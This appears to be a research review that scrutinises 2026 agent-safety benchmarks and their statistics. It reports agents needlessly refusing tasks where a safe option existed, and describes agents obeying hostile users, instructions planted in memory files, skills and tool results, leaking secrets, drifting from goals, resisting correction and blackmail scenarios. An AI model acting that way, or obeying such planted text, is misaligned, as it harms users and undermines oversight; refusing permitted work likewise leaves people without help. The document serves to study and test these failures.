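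Two features of the test also suggest that accuracy would be lower elsewhere. Luo and colleagues kept the 200 test runs out of the example collections, but did not exclude other runs of the same tasks. Each task appears under 16 conditions with six different agents, so a judge could have seen a labelled example of the same task. They also picked DeepSeek because it was the most accurate of three models on these test runs, which biases the reported accuracy slightly upward. The other two models scored between 92.0% and 96.0%, so the choice of model made little difference.

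Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, divide the work differently. A language model breaks the user's request into small facts and extracts each one from the run, and a formal checker decides whether the facts satisfy the requirements together. In their example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with a hotel that starts on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that arrives on March 16 and a hotel from March 15. The extracted facts produce two conditions:

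- Budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true.
- Dates: March 15 ≥ March 16, which is false.

The run fails because both conditions must be true for it to pass. An ordinary judge might check that the trip is within budget but miss the wasted night.

The table shows average accuracy over seven agents, calculated from the published results. The judge is Claude Opus 4.5 in every column.

| Benchmark | Ordinary judge | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
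|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe behaviour) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (following a user's constraints) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Guo and colleagues' tasks (deceptive reports) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge makes the model work through many small questions before it reaches a verdict, and this is a likelier reason for its advantage over Python than the formal checker's mathematical guarantees, which Zhou and colleagues credit. I doubt that the guarantees explain much of the advantage, because once a model has extracted two dates, a line of Python compares them just as correctly as a theorem prover does. A Python checker could also make the model work through many small questions.

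The guarantee also covers only the last step. If the model extracts the wrong arrival date, the checker will prove a wrong conclusion. If a verdict depends on ten facts and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, independently, all ten will be right in only 74% of runs. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors came from the model's part of the work.

Their standard of accuracy is weaker than Workerville's because no people labelled the runs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each assessed every run three times, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. Although Opus 4.5 was one of the voters, it matched the majority on only 53% to 74% of runs when tested as an ordinary judge, depending on the agent and benchmark. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about both the vote and the judge.

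### Which method suits which harm

Code is the better choice when a harm leaves a definite trace that someone can describe in advance, such as a planted key in an outsider's mailbox, a transfer above a limit or a deleted file. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses both code and a model judge. In 50 of its 300 tasks, a malicious pop-up appears on the screen, and a program counts the attack as successful if the agent clicked inside the pop-up. The other 250 tasks have no such simple test, so GPT-4o judges them from the full run and a description of the harm.

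*HAS-Bench* (2026), which evaluates agents that work with people, makes this a general rule. It uses judges only for outcomes in natural language and for the quality of an interaction, such as whether the agent asked a useful question before acting. Programs decide everything they can compute from the environment's state and the run's record, including whether the agent respected limits on protected actions.

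For forbidden routes, the choice between a code check and a model judge depends on the rule. Code can check that an approval existed and was still valid when the agent acted. It can't easily check whether the agent described the action honestly to the person who approved it. A model judge is better suited to that if it has the tool record as well as the conversation.

Failures of supervision, unnecessary refusals and misleading reports mostly need a model judge too, because the same action may be right or wrong depending on what someone said earlier. People also disagree most about these cases. Written criteria for each case and labelled examples probably help. Testers should report how often people agreed with each other alongside the judge's accuracy.

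Model judges depend on good evidence as much as code checks do. In the audit of computer-use benchmarks, two judges looked for runs that the official checks had wrongly failed. Without screenshots, one judge found 8 such runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. The 71% result in BLINDSPOT suggests that a judge has the weakest evidence when it sees only the agent's closing message.

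Harms that nobody anticipated are the hardest to detect. Code checks can't look for them, so a model judge with access to the environment has a better chance of noticing, for example, a leak through a calendar invitation. But a judge that reads every run will also raise false alarms, which become a serious problem when real violations are rare.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs disclose a secret, and a judge is right 98% of the time on both safe and unsafe runs, about as good as Workerville's judge for disclosure. It will flag nearly all 10 disclosures and about 20 harmless runs, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. The roughly 30 flagged runs are few enough for a tester to check against the tool record, but counting them all as violations would put the disclosure rate at about 3% instead of 1%.

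## What full framework runs found

Agents in VERA's tests committed the target violation in about nine out of ten runs when a hostile user attacked them. Feng and colleagues ran four agent frameworks in each of VERA's three settings and reported the execution success rate (ESR), the share of attempted runs that finish without an infrastructure failure and meet the condition for their setting.

| Setting | What ESR counts | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw | Hermes | Average |
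|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Completed tasks | 80.1% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |
| Hostile user | Violations | 95.2% | 91.1% | 82.8% | 93.4% | 90.6% |
| Hostile user and altered tool results | Violations | 93.1% | 95.8% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 93.9% |
| All runs pooled | Both | 88.6% | 84.1% | 70.3% | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The median run used 155,000 input tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), 3,000 output tokens and 11 tool calls. The input is much larger than the output because agent frameworks usually resend the whole conversation to the model at every step. Five percent of runs used over 789,000 input tokens.

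### What the rates count

ESR counts good outcomes in benign runs and bad outcomes in attacked runs, so the pooled row is not a violation rate. With equal numbers of runs in each setting, an agent that completed every ordinary task and never committed a violation would have a pooled ESR of 33%. An agent that did whatever anyone asked would score 100%, and one that never started would score 0%.

The settings are also weighted differently for each framework. At least half of OpenClaw's runs must have been benign to produce its pooled figure of 70.3%, while benign runs made up less than half of the total for each of the other frameworks. If the settings had equal shares of its runs, OpenClaw would have scored 76.6%. Feng and colleagues nevertheless use the pooled ranking to argue that Claude Code and Hermes are more susceptible to attack.

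Another problem is that ESR counts an attacked run that crashes because of an infrastructure failure the same way as a refusal by the agent. Feng and colleagues say that OpenClaw had more of these failures than the others, but don't say how many. If one in ten of its runs with a hostile user had crashed, the violation rate among the remaining runs would be 92%, slightly higher than Codex's published rate.

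In V³AST-Bench, Feng, Xiong and colleagues use "capability twin tasks" to check whether an agent can carry out a workflow. This distinguishes an agent that avoids harm from one that is unable to cause it. VERA's benign variants could serve a similar purpose if testers compared results case by case.

Feng and colleagues break ESR down by risk, environment and attack method, but these tables also combine benign and attacked runs. The ESRs of 95.3% for integrity risks and 79.0% for harmful output therefore don't show which violation is easier to cause.

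The individual cells also seem to contain few runs. If all four frameworks had run all 4,800 tests, the 80 cells, each pairing a risk group with an environment group, would average 240 runs. However, 69 of the 80 percentages match a fraction with a denominator of 23 or less (76.9% is 10/13, for example, and 58.3% is 7/12), which would be very unlikely with 240 runs per cell. Feng and colleagues offer explanations for individual cells, such as the 42.9% for social engineering in customer-relationship software, but that figure may be 3 runs out of 7.

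### Which models produced the rates

Feng and colleagues name five models that ran inside the frameworks: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3, and three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Qwen 3.7. None is a Claude model. Claude Code is a framework that can run other companies' models, so its 95.2% is not a result for Claude.

The table doesn't show which model, or mix of models, produced each column. Feng and colleagues attribute differences between the columns to the frameworks, for example to Claude Code's "safety filters". If the columns used different models, the models could explain them just as well.

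The choice of model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. In AutoRedClaw, Li and colleagues tested OpenClaw with already poisoned files and found an attack success rate of 44.7% with GPT-5.4 and 90.7% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. This 46-percentage-point gap is far larger than any gap between frameworks in VERA's attacked runs.

### How much did the adaptive driver contribute?

The average rate is 20.1 points higher with a hostile user than in benign runs. Feng and colleagues say this gap "quantifies the value of runtime-adaptive interaction", meaning the test driver's ability to reword requests and change tactics. But the condition for success also differs between the two kinds of run. In the payment key example, a benign run succeeds only if the agent answers the contractor's question properly, while an attacked run succeeds as soon as the key reaches an outsider.

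Feng and colleagues write that benign rates are lower than attack rates because a benign verifier checks several conditions, while an attack verifier needs only one harmful change. Their data can't show how much of the gap comes from the driver and how much from the attack verifier's easier condition.

Measuring the driver's effect would require running the same attacks and verifiers with a fixed script of user messages. Feng and colleagues report no such run. They say their rates are well above those of benchmarks with fixed prompts, but they don't name the benchmarks or give rates for them.

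Jia and colleagues tested the effect of conversation length by running 180 SAGE scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten, keeping the model, attacker settings and judge the same. The share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. The increase was clearest in scenarios where small errors build up over many steps, from 62.9% to 80.0%. These results suggest that longer conversations expose some additional failures, but they don't measure the value of an adaptive attacker, because both conditions used one.

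VERA's two attacked settings are easier to compare because both count violations. A hostile user alone caused violations in an average of 90.6% of runs. Altering tool results as well raised that by 3.3 points, which Feng and colleagues call modest, but there was little room for an increase. The share of runs without a confirmed violation fell by about a third, from 9.4% to 6.1%. Altered tool results might have a much larger effect on agents that usually resist hostile users.

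Claude Code's rate fell by 2.1 points when the gateway altered tool results. Feng and colleagues suggest that Claude Code is better at detecting injected text. A difference this small could easily be due to chance with 200 runs in each setting, but probably not with 1,600.

### Could selection or faulty verifiers raise the rates?

A benchmark can have a high attack success rate because its makers kept the attacks that worked. ESR is defined over attempted runs, so discarding failed runs afterwards should not affect the published figures. But Feng and colleagues release only "retained" runs and say that VERA retains "verified executions". If "verified" means that the verifier confirmed success, violation rates calculated from the released data will be too high.

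Selection may also have happened before the final runs. VERA turned only a small share of its candidate goals into scenarios and used verified runs to refine those scenarios. If the refinement favoured scenarios in which an attack had already worked, it would have raised the final rates. The benign completion rate of 70.5% suggests that Feng and colleagues did not remove every test that failed, but they could still have selected among the attacks.

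AutoRedClaw shows how large such an effect can be. Li and colleagues generated 1,500 samples and tried them on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the samples designed to poison the agent's files, 20.1% were usable, as were 46.1% of those that started from poisoned files. On the benchmark they built from successful samples, attacks on the same agent succeeded 81.3% and 90.7% of the time, respectively. Some rejected samples had technical defects, so the lower figures understate how often a well-formed attack works.

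Faulty verifiers could also raise VERA's rates by counting harmless outcomes as violations. Feng and colleagues report no human audit of the verifiers. They acknowledge that a failed benign run may mean the generated setup or verifier is wrong, but don't say how many failures had this cause.

The quality of verifiers written by the same model can vary greatly with the agent framework it runs in. Zhang and colleagues, who built Veritas, had one model write verifiers in several frameworks. Its score on their quality measure ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 for tau2-bench and from −0.04 to 0.39 for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An audit of VERA could be small. If people checked 100 randomly chosen violations and found no mistakes, the true share of false alarms would probably be below 3%.

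VERA may also miss violations, because it skips the verifier when the driver reports failure. But the published rates are above 90%, so counting missed violations could raise them by only a few points, whereas false alarms could have inflated them by much more.

The attacker in these tests is always the user. Even if every verdict is correct, the results are evidence that agents rarely resist a persistent user who requests something forbidden, but they provide much less evidence about how agents respond to a stranger who can only email them.

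### SAGE's results for 12 models

SAGE found a lower average rate of unsafe episodes and much larger differences between models. Jia and colleagues ran 12 models on 1,072 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt, and an LLM judge labelled 47.1% of the 25,728 episodes unsafe.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rates, both below 10%, followed by GLM-5.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Doubao-Seed-1.6 were above 70%, and Llama 3.3 70B was above 80%. The newer Gemini 3 Flash Preview did much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these rates may not apply to models released later in 2026.

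According to GPT-5.4, the main judge, agents did worst in these categories:

| Type of failure | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| Trusting misleading context | 77.9% |
| Letting errors build up over a long task | 71.5% |
| Drifting from the original goal | 67.7% |
| Giving in to pressure or manipulation | 64.7% |
| Ignoring harmful side effects | 61.9% |

The building permit with a pending fire inspection is in the first category. GPT-5.4 reported lower rates for failures with clearer boundaries, such as continuing after an order to stop or making a decision reserved for a person.

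Part of this ranking depends on the judge. GPT-5.4 also gave relatively low unsafe rates for resisting correction and leaving an inadequate audit trail. Llama 4 Maverick labelled 84.7% and 85.0% of the same episodes unsafe, respectively, its highest rates for any category. It even labelled Claude Sonnet 4.6 unsafe in 88.1% of the correction episodes. Both judges gave high rates for misleading context and long tasks, so those results are more reliable.

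Jia and colleagues also tested the effect of a warning. They compared a prompt that described the agent as "trusted to operate independently" within normal limits with one that strictly prohibited actions outside normal operations and instructed the agent to pay attention to safety risks. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most models and most types of risk, but it had little effect on most models for the group of risks that includes misleading context and long tasks. This makes sense because an agent relying on a false summary may not recognize that the warning applies.

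The comparison included no neutral prompt, so the statement of trust may explain some of the difference by making agents act more boldly. The 47.1% average weights the two prompts equally, and a company that uses neither may see a different rate.

The names of SAGE's simulated tools may also have influenced the results. In two published examples of unauthorized decisions, the forbidden tool is named "generated_risky_decision_tool". Agents can see tool names, so a model might avoid this tool because of its name rather than because the decision needed a person's approval. This could make the rate for that category too low.

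### Are more capable agents easier to attack?

Feng and colleagues argue that agents have a "structural property": the abilities that make them useful also make them vulnerable. The evidence is weak because it comes from only four frameworks and the pattern is inconsistent. Claude Code completed the most ordinary tasks but had only the third-highest violation rate when the gateway altered tool results. OpenClaw's crashes would also lower both its completion rate and its violation rate, so the two rates could be correlated even if capability had no effect.

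Jia and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 2,688 SAGE episodes. Models with fewer unsafe episodes generally made more progress on their tasks, as judged by GPT-4o mini. The rank correlation between the unsafe rate and the rate of full or partial completion was −0.85.

| Model | Unsafe | Task fully or partly completed | Refused although a safe option existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
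| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 52.2% | 25.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.1% | 62.5% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 42.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1.8% |

Part of this correlation probably comes from SAGE's tasks, since an agent that closes the building permit too early has both acted unsafely and done the job badly. The two Claude models had low unsafe rates, but they also refused more often than necessary.

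AutoRedClaw did find a trade-off between security and task completion when comparing frameworks. SeClaw, a framework designed for security, had average attack success rates of 13.0% and 10.5% in the two main parts of the benchmark, compared with 65.7% and 69.2% for OpenClaw. But SeClaw completed only about half of its ordinary tasks, while OpenClaw completed about three-quarters. One way to reconcile these results is that a better model can be both safer and more useful, while framework restrictions tend to block legitimate work too. None of the three studies tests this directly.

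### AutoRedClaw's results by framework and model

Li and colleagues tested seven frameworks with up to four models each and report which model produced each result. In the tests of planting instructions in the agent's lasting files, the attack success rate was 65.0% for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 26.7% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When those files were already poisoned, the rates were 65.0% and 21.7%. These figures come from 60 cases per part, because Li and colleagues tested coding agents only on attacks that use instruction files or skills (packages of instructions for particular tasks). The other frameworks ran 150 cases per part. For a fair comparison, the table includes OpenClaw's results only for the same two kinds of attack:

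| Model | Part of the benchmark | In OpenClaw | In its maker's coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Planting instructions | 46.7% | 26.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Files already poisoned | 80.0% | 21.7% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | Planting instructions | 55.0% | 65.0% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 | Files already poisoned | 51.7% | 65.0% (Codex) |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much safer in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.4 was no safer in Codex. Some of Claude Code's advantage may come from the choice of cases, since the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked on OpenClaw. That bias should also have favored Codex, which makes its higher rates more surprising, although a gap of 10 points on 60 cases could be due to chance.

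Li and colleagues also say that Claude Code's security came with a large loss of functionality. The matched cases support this only in part. In the planting tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 56.7% of ordinary tasks in Claude Code and 61.7% in OpenClaw, a small difference. With poisoned files, the difference was large, at 50.0% in Claude Code and 85.0% in OpenClaw.

The benchmark also includes 30 ordinary prompt injections, which try to hijack the agent during a single task without changing its stored files. Seven succeeded against Codex and five against Claude Code, too few to show that either agent is safer.

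### Why the rates can't be compared directly

VERA's 90.6% and SAGE's 47.1% don't mean that VERA found twice as much danger, because the two frameworks ran different tests on different agents.

| | VERA | SAGE | AutoRedClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Four frameworks, model not given for each result | 12 models in one test program | Seven frameworks, four named models |
| Attacker | Model playing the user, sometimes with altered tool results | Model playing an insistent user | Text planted in files and web pages |
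| Conversation limit | Ten turns | Four turns | No attacker in the conversation |
| Tools | Working services in a sandbox | Simulated tools | The agent's own tools |
| Verdict | Driver's report confirmed by a program | LLM judge | Program that checks the final state |

SAGE and VERA also define a violation differently. SAGE can label an agent unsafe for recommending a more expensive headset than the task called for, while most of VERA's risks involve an attacker's goal, such as stealing data. Because of these differences, no single adjustment could make the two rates comparable.

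A model that resists almost all prompt injection attacks on one benchmark can fail often on another. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, and attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. On DTap, a benchmark designed for assistants like OpenClaw, attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 25.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AutoRedClaw's tests of planting instructions, the rates were 64.7% and 62.0%.

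*HarnessSafe* (2026) tests all four of VERA's frameworks against attacks that persist through an agent's memory, skills and other stored material. It reports an attack success rate of 10.81% for Hermes, compared with over 90% in both of VERA's attacked settings. Claude Code had the highest violation rate of the four when VERA's driver played a hostile user, but *HarnessSafe* gives it the second-best overall safety score, behind Codex. A company choosing between frameworks therefore needs results for its own model and the attacks it expects to face.

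No other group appears to have published a run of VERA-Bench between its release in July 2026 and early December. The Hugging Face page for Feng and colleagues' paper lists no models, datasets or demos that cite it, though researchers may have used the code without linking to that page. The most useful replication would name the model behind each result, report crashes separately and run the same attacks with both an adaptive driver and a fixed script.

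## Audits of what the tests cover and what the scores mean

A company that has test results for its own model and framework still needs to know which dangers the tests left out and what a good score means. In 2026, several groups studied these questions by auditing the benchmarks instead of the agents.

### Turning a benchmark into rules

*Who Tests the Testers?*, released in March 2026, describes SafeAudit, a method for estimating how much unsafe behaviour an existing benchmark misses. It has four steps:

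1. A language model reads the descriptions of an agent's tools and writes 25 failure patterns. Each pattern combines a user's goal, a chain of tool calls and a point where the chain could go wrong.
2. The model turns each pattern into 20 concrete requests, for a total of 500 test cases. It varies the user's job and how much the user leaves to the agent's judgement.
3. A model writes a rule for each test in the existing benchmark, starting with "MUST" or "MUST NOT". An algorithm picks the rule that makes the agent safe on the most benchmark tests, then the rule that fixes the most remaining tests, and so on. After people have removed duplicates, each environment has 7 to 20 rules.
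4. The agent attempts the new test cases with these rules in its instructions. If it still behaves unsafely, the case counts as uncovered.

The idea is that if rules learned from a benchmark don't prevent a failure, the benchmark probably didn't contain that kind of failure.

In one of the paper's examples, which involves no attack, a user asks an email agent to forward a quarterly financial report to "the billing head". The contact search returns two people, an employee and an outside contractor. The agent picks the first result without asking and sends the confidential report to the contractor.

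SafeAudit summarizes its results in an uncovered rate:

uncovered rate = cases that stay unsafe under every rule / all generated cases

According to the published algorithm, the agent gets only one rule at a time. Suppose SafeAudit generates ten email requests and the benchmark has produced two rules. The first requires the agent to ask the user when a search returns several people. With this rule, the agent handles four requests safely, and SafeAudit removes them. The agent then tries the other six with the second rule, which forbids sending financial documents outside the company. It handles three safely, so three of the ten requests remain and the uncovered rate is 30%.

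The denominator includes requests that this agent would have handled safely without any rule. If two of the ten are like this, three of the eight dangerous requests are uncovered, or 37.5%. An agent that is safer without rules will therefore have a lower uncovered rate on the same benchmark.

The SafeAudit team audited three benchmarks in four environments each, using three inexpensive models as agents. The table shows the average uncovered rate over the four environments:

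| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

The paper's main claim is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered. The average over all 36 combinations of environment and model is 31%, but only 19 of the 36 exceed 20%, and none of those 19 is from AgentHarm.

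SafeAudit also had a higher uncovered rate than an adapted version of SIRAJ, which generates tests from fixed risk categories, in 31 of the 36 combinations. In four of the five exceptions, the rates differed by less than four percentage points. These differences could easily be due to chance, since SafeAudit's own rate varied by a standard deviation of 5 to 9 points when the order of the rules changed. In the fifth, which used Llama 3.1 8B and a set of utility tools, the adapted SIRAJ had an uncovered rate of 50.0%, compared with 34.6% for SafeAudit. The adapted version also seems to lack SIRAJ's step of rewriting tests that the agent refuses, so the full method might have a higher uncovered rate than this comparison shows.

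### Missing tests or disobedient agents?

The uncovered rate measures the benchmark only if agents follow the rules they are given. Results for stronger models suggest that the rate depends heavily on the agent, even when the benchmark's gaps are the same. In five environments from Agent-SafetyBench, uncovered rates were 6.6% to 13.4% with GPT-5 and 27.8% to 46.4% with Qwen3-32B. In the email environment, the rate was 9.8% with GPT-5 and 56.4% with GPT-4o mini.

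*Who Tests the Testers?* attributes GPT-5's low rates to stronger safety training and a better ability to apply the rules to new cases. That is plausible, but it concedes that the rate partly measures how well an agent generalizes from rules. A case can stay unsafe for at least three reasons:

- The benchmark has no test of this kind.
- The benchmark has such a test, but the rule derived from it is too narrow. (The SafeAudit team preferred specific rules because general ones such as "MUST verify all data" had little effect.)
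- A suitable rule exists and the agent ignores it.

Only the first is a gap in the benchmark. The paper's novelty analysis gives some idea of how common the others are. A model labelled each leftover case by how the fault arose (for example, through outdated information), the stage at which it occurred and the detail that separated the right action from the wrong one, then looked for a match among the benchmark's own tests. In most environments, more than half of the leftover cases had no match. For ToolSafety the figure was about 40% to 55%, so roughly half of the "uncovered" cases there repeated a pattern already in the benchmark.

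The generator's instructions also raise the uncovered rate, because they tell the model to "maximize rule resistance" and discard patterns that a simple rule would block. The 500 cases are therefore deliberately difficult, so the rate doesn't estimate how often an agent that passed the benchmark would fail with ordinary users.

Other errors lower the uncovered rate. SafeAudit permanently removes a case after a single safe run. If an agent ignores every rule but happens to act safely in one run out of ten, a case in the email environment, which has 12 rules, has a 0.9¹² ≈ 28% chance of remaining in the count. A weak agent may also look safe because it can't complete the workflow. Llama 3.1 8B had low uncovered rates on Agent-SafetyBench, but it completed only 56% to 72% of harmless tasks without the rules, compared with 84% to 92% for GPT-4o mini.

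The labels come from a small LLM judge that Agent-SafetyBench trained and reported to be 91.5% accurate. SafeAudit checked its results with a second judge, GPT-4.1. Under GPT-4.1, SafeAudit still found more uncovered cases than a simple request for unsafe scenarios did, but its lead shrank from 25 to 12 points for email and from 31 to 14 for home automation. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

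Two controls would help separate gaps in a benchmark from agents' failures to follow the rules. The first is to derive the rules from half of a benchmark and measure the uncovered rate on the other half. Since both halves contain similar tests, most of the remaining unsafe cases would reflect weak rules or agents not following them. The second is to write a new rule for each leftover case. If the agent stays unsafe even with that rule, a gap in the benchmark doesn't explain the failure. With these controls, SafeAudit would be a useful check on VERA-Bench, which leaves most pairs of risks and methods untested.

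### Four benchmarks and their rankings

Li and colleagues, who surveyed 40 agent-safety benchmarks in May 2026, scored 12 models on four of them to test whether the benchmarks agree on which models are safer. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys instructions hidden in tool results. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target.

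The reported rates of unsafe behaviour for five of the models show how much the order changes:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues summarize the agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. If *m* benchmarks each rank *n* models, then

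W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

To find S, one adds up each model's ranks and then sums the squared differences between these totals and their average. If two benchmarks rank three models in the same order, the totals are 2, 4 and 6, so S = 8 and W = 1. If the orders are opposite, each total is 4, so S and W are both 0.

For the four benchmarks, Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, meaning that random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Four random rankings would average W = 0.25, because some agreement is expected by chance.

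The sample is too small to rule out moderate agreement between the benchmarks. Only 11 models had results on all four, so W would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. That corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.28 between pairs of benchmarks. If the true correlation were that high, a study of this size would find no significant agreement about half the time. InjecAgent adds almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the 11 models scored 0% on it and the other failed a single test out of 50.

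The AgentDojo scores look doubtful too. Three leading models failed every AgentDojo test but no InjecAgent test, although both benchmarks test how agents handle hidden instructions. When the AutoRedClaw researchers ran GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, compared with the 100% that Li and colleagues report for the three models. Li and colleagues attribute the 100% to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones. But they calculated the attack rate as one minus the benchmark's security score, so if they misunderstood what that score counts, the safest models would look the most vulnerable. They point out that four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces gave similar rankings, but the rankings would also be similar if the scores were reversed in all four.

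This is only a possibility, and the two teams may have used different attacks or settings, but it greatly affects the conclusion. W recalculated from the published scores, with the standard correction for ties, is 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo ranking raises it to 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01, and the same data would then be evidence that the benchmarks agree. Rerunning a few of the AgentDojo tests and reading the trajectories would show whether the ranking should be reversed.

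### More models, and a trade-off that disappeared

A second audit provides independent evidence that benchmarks disagree. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Eighteen models had results on three of the benchmarks, including R-Judge, in which a model labels stored records of agent runs as safe or unsafe. In this table, higher is better in every column:

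| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognized | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 32% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79% | 94% | 42% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 81% | 24% |

Llama 3.1 8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst score on the R-Judge measure. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's limited ability may explain part of its good result.

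Its InjecAgent score of 32% is also hard to interpret, because it covers only the 116 valid outputs out of 300. The score would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. The way a tester handles invalid outputs can matter more than the difference between two models.

The disagreement probably isn't due to the choice of test items. When Wang and colleagues split each of these three benchmarks in half at random, the two halves ranked the models in nearly the same order. The benchmarks seem to measure different things fairly consistently. (This check doesn't cover variation between runs, because each model took each benchmark only once.)

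When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, those that recognized more harmless R-Judge records tended to score worse on AgentHarm (rank correlation −0.64), which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative. This is a good reason to distrust broad claims based on a few systems, such as VERA's claim, based on four agent frameworks, that more useful agents are easier to attack.

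Wang and colleagues also tested whether a safety score predicts behaviour elsewhere. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test. This suggests that AgentHarm measures compliance with harmful requests, as the other test does. None of the three benchmarks clearly predicted whether a model would avoid blackmail or leaks in fictional workplace scenarios. The estimated correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.37, but with about 18 models the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6. A company worried about insider-style misbehaviour therefore can't rely on a good score for refusing harmful requests, though the two may still be related.

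### A judge that calls everything unsafe

The clearest result of this audit concerns R-Judge's main measure, the F1 score, which combines precision (here, the share of flagged records that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of unsafe records in the data. Its F1 score is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In the current version of R-Judge, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so π = 52.7% and this judge's F1 score is 69.0%.

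Wang and colleagues found that this useless judge scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five have F1 scores of 30% to 57%, although they can all distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. GPT-4o's 74%, the best score in the original R-Judge study, is only five points above the useless judge's 69%, a much smaller lead than it has over random guessing.

F1 behaves this way because it gives no direct credit for recognizing harmless records. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of unsafe records caught and the share of harmless records recognized. On this measure, the judge that calls everything unsafe gets 50% and o3-mini gets 76%, although o3-mini's F1 score of 70.2% is barely above that judge's.

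This baseline is helpful for reading an experiment in which Feng and colleagues used VERA's data to train a guard model. They started with Qwen3Guard, an existing model for labelling unsafe content, and fine-tuned it on records from VERA. On VERA's own data, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 93.0% and the share of unsafe runs caught rose from 46.8% to 90.3%. They then tested the model on R-Judge to find out whether the improvement carried over. The table adds the useless judge for comparison:

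| Guard model on R-Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe caught | Harmless recognized | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything unsafe | 52.7% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 69.0% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 53.7% | 100% | 2% | 51% | 69.5% |
| BraveGuard | 57.8% | 91.2% | 21% | 56% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3Guard before training | 59.4% | 32.3% | 90% | 61% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3Guard after training | 61.7% | 77.9% | 44% | 61% | 68.4% |

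(Feng and colleagues don't report the shares of harmless records recognized or the balanced accuracies. Both follow from their other figures if 52.7% of the records were unsafe.)

LlamaGuard3 caught every unsafe record, but only because it labelled almost every record unsafe. The model trained on VERA had the highest accuracy, but its F1 score was slightly lower than LlamaGuard3's. Training raised its accuracy by 2.3 points, or about 13 of the 571 records.

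The model's balanced accuracies are the same before and after training on VERA, so they don't support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that training appears to improve its ability to separate harmful from harmless cases in new data. The trained model caught many more unsafe records but also raised many more false alarms. It seems to have become more likely to label any record unsafe, without getting better at telling unsafe records from safe ones. Someone who needs to catch more violations may still prefer the trained model, but lowering the original model's threshold for calling a record unsafe might have had a similar effect.

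The gain on VERA's own data may also be less meaningful than it looks. The accuracy, recall and F1 that Feng and colleagues report for their model imply that about 62% of the test runs were unsafe. The expected share would be the same if VERA's three settings were equally common, every benign run counted as safe, and attacks succeeded at VERA's published rates. On such a test set, a classifier could be right about 95% of the time by calling every attacked run unsafe and every benign run safe, without considering what the agent did.

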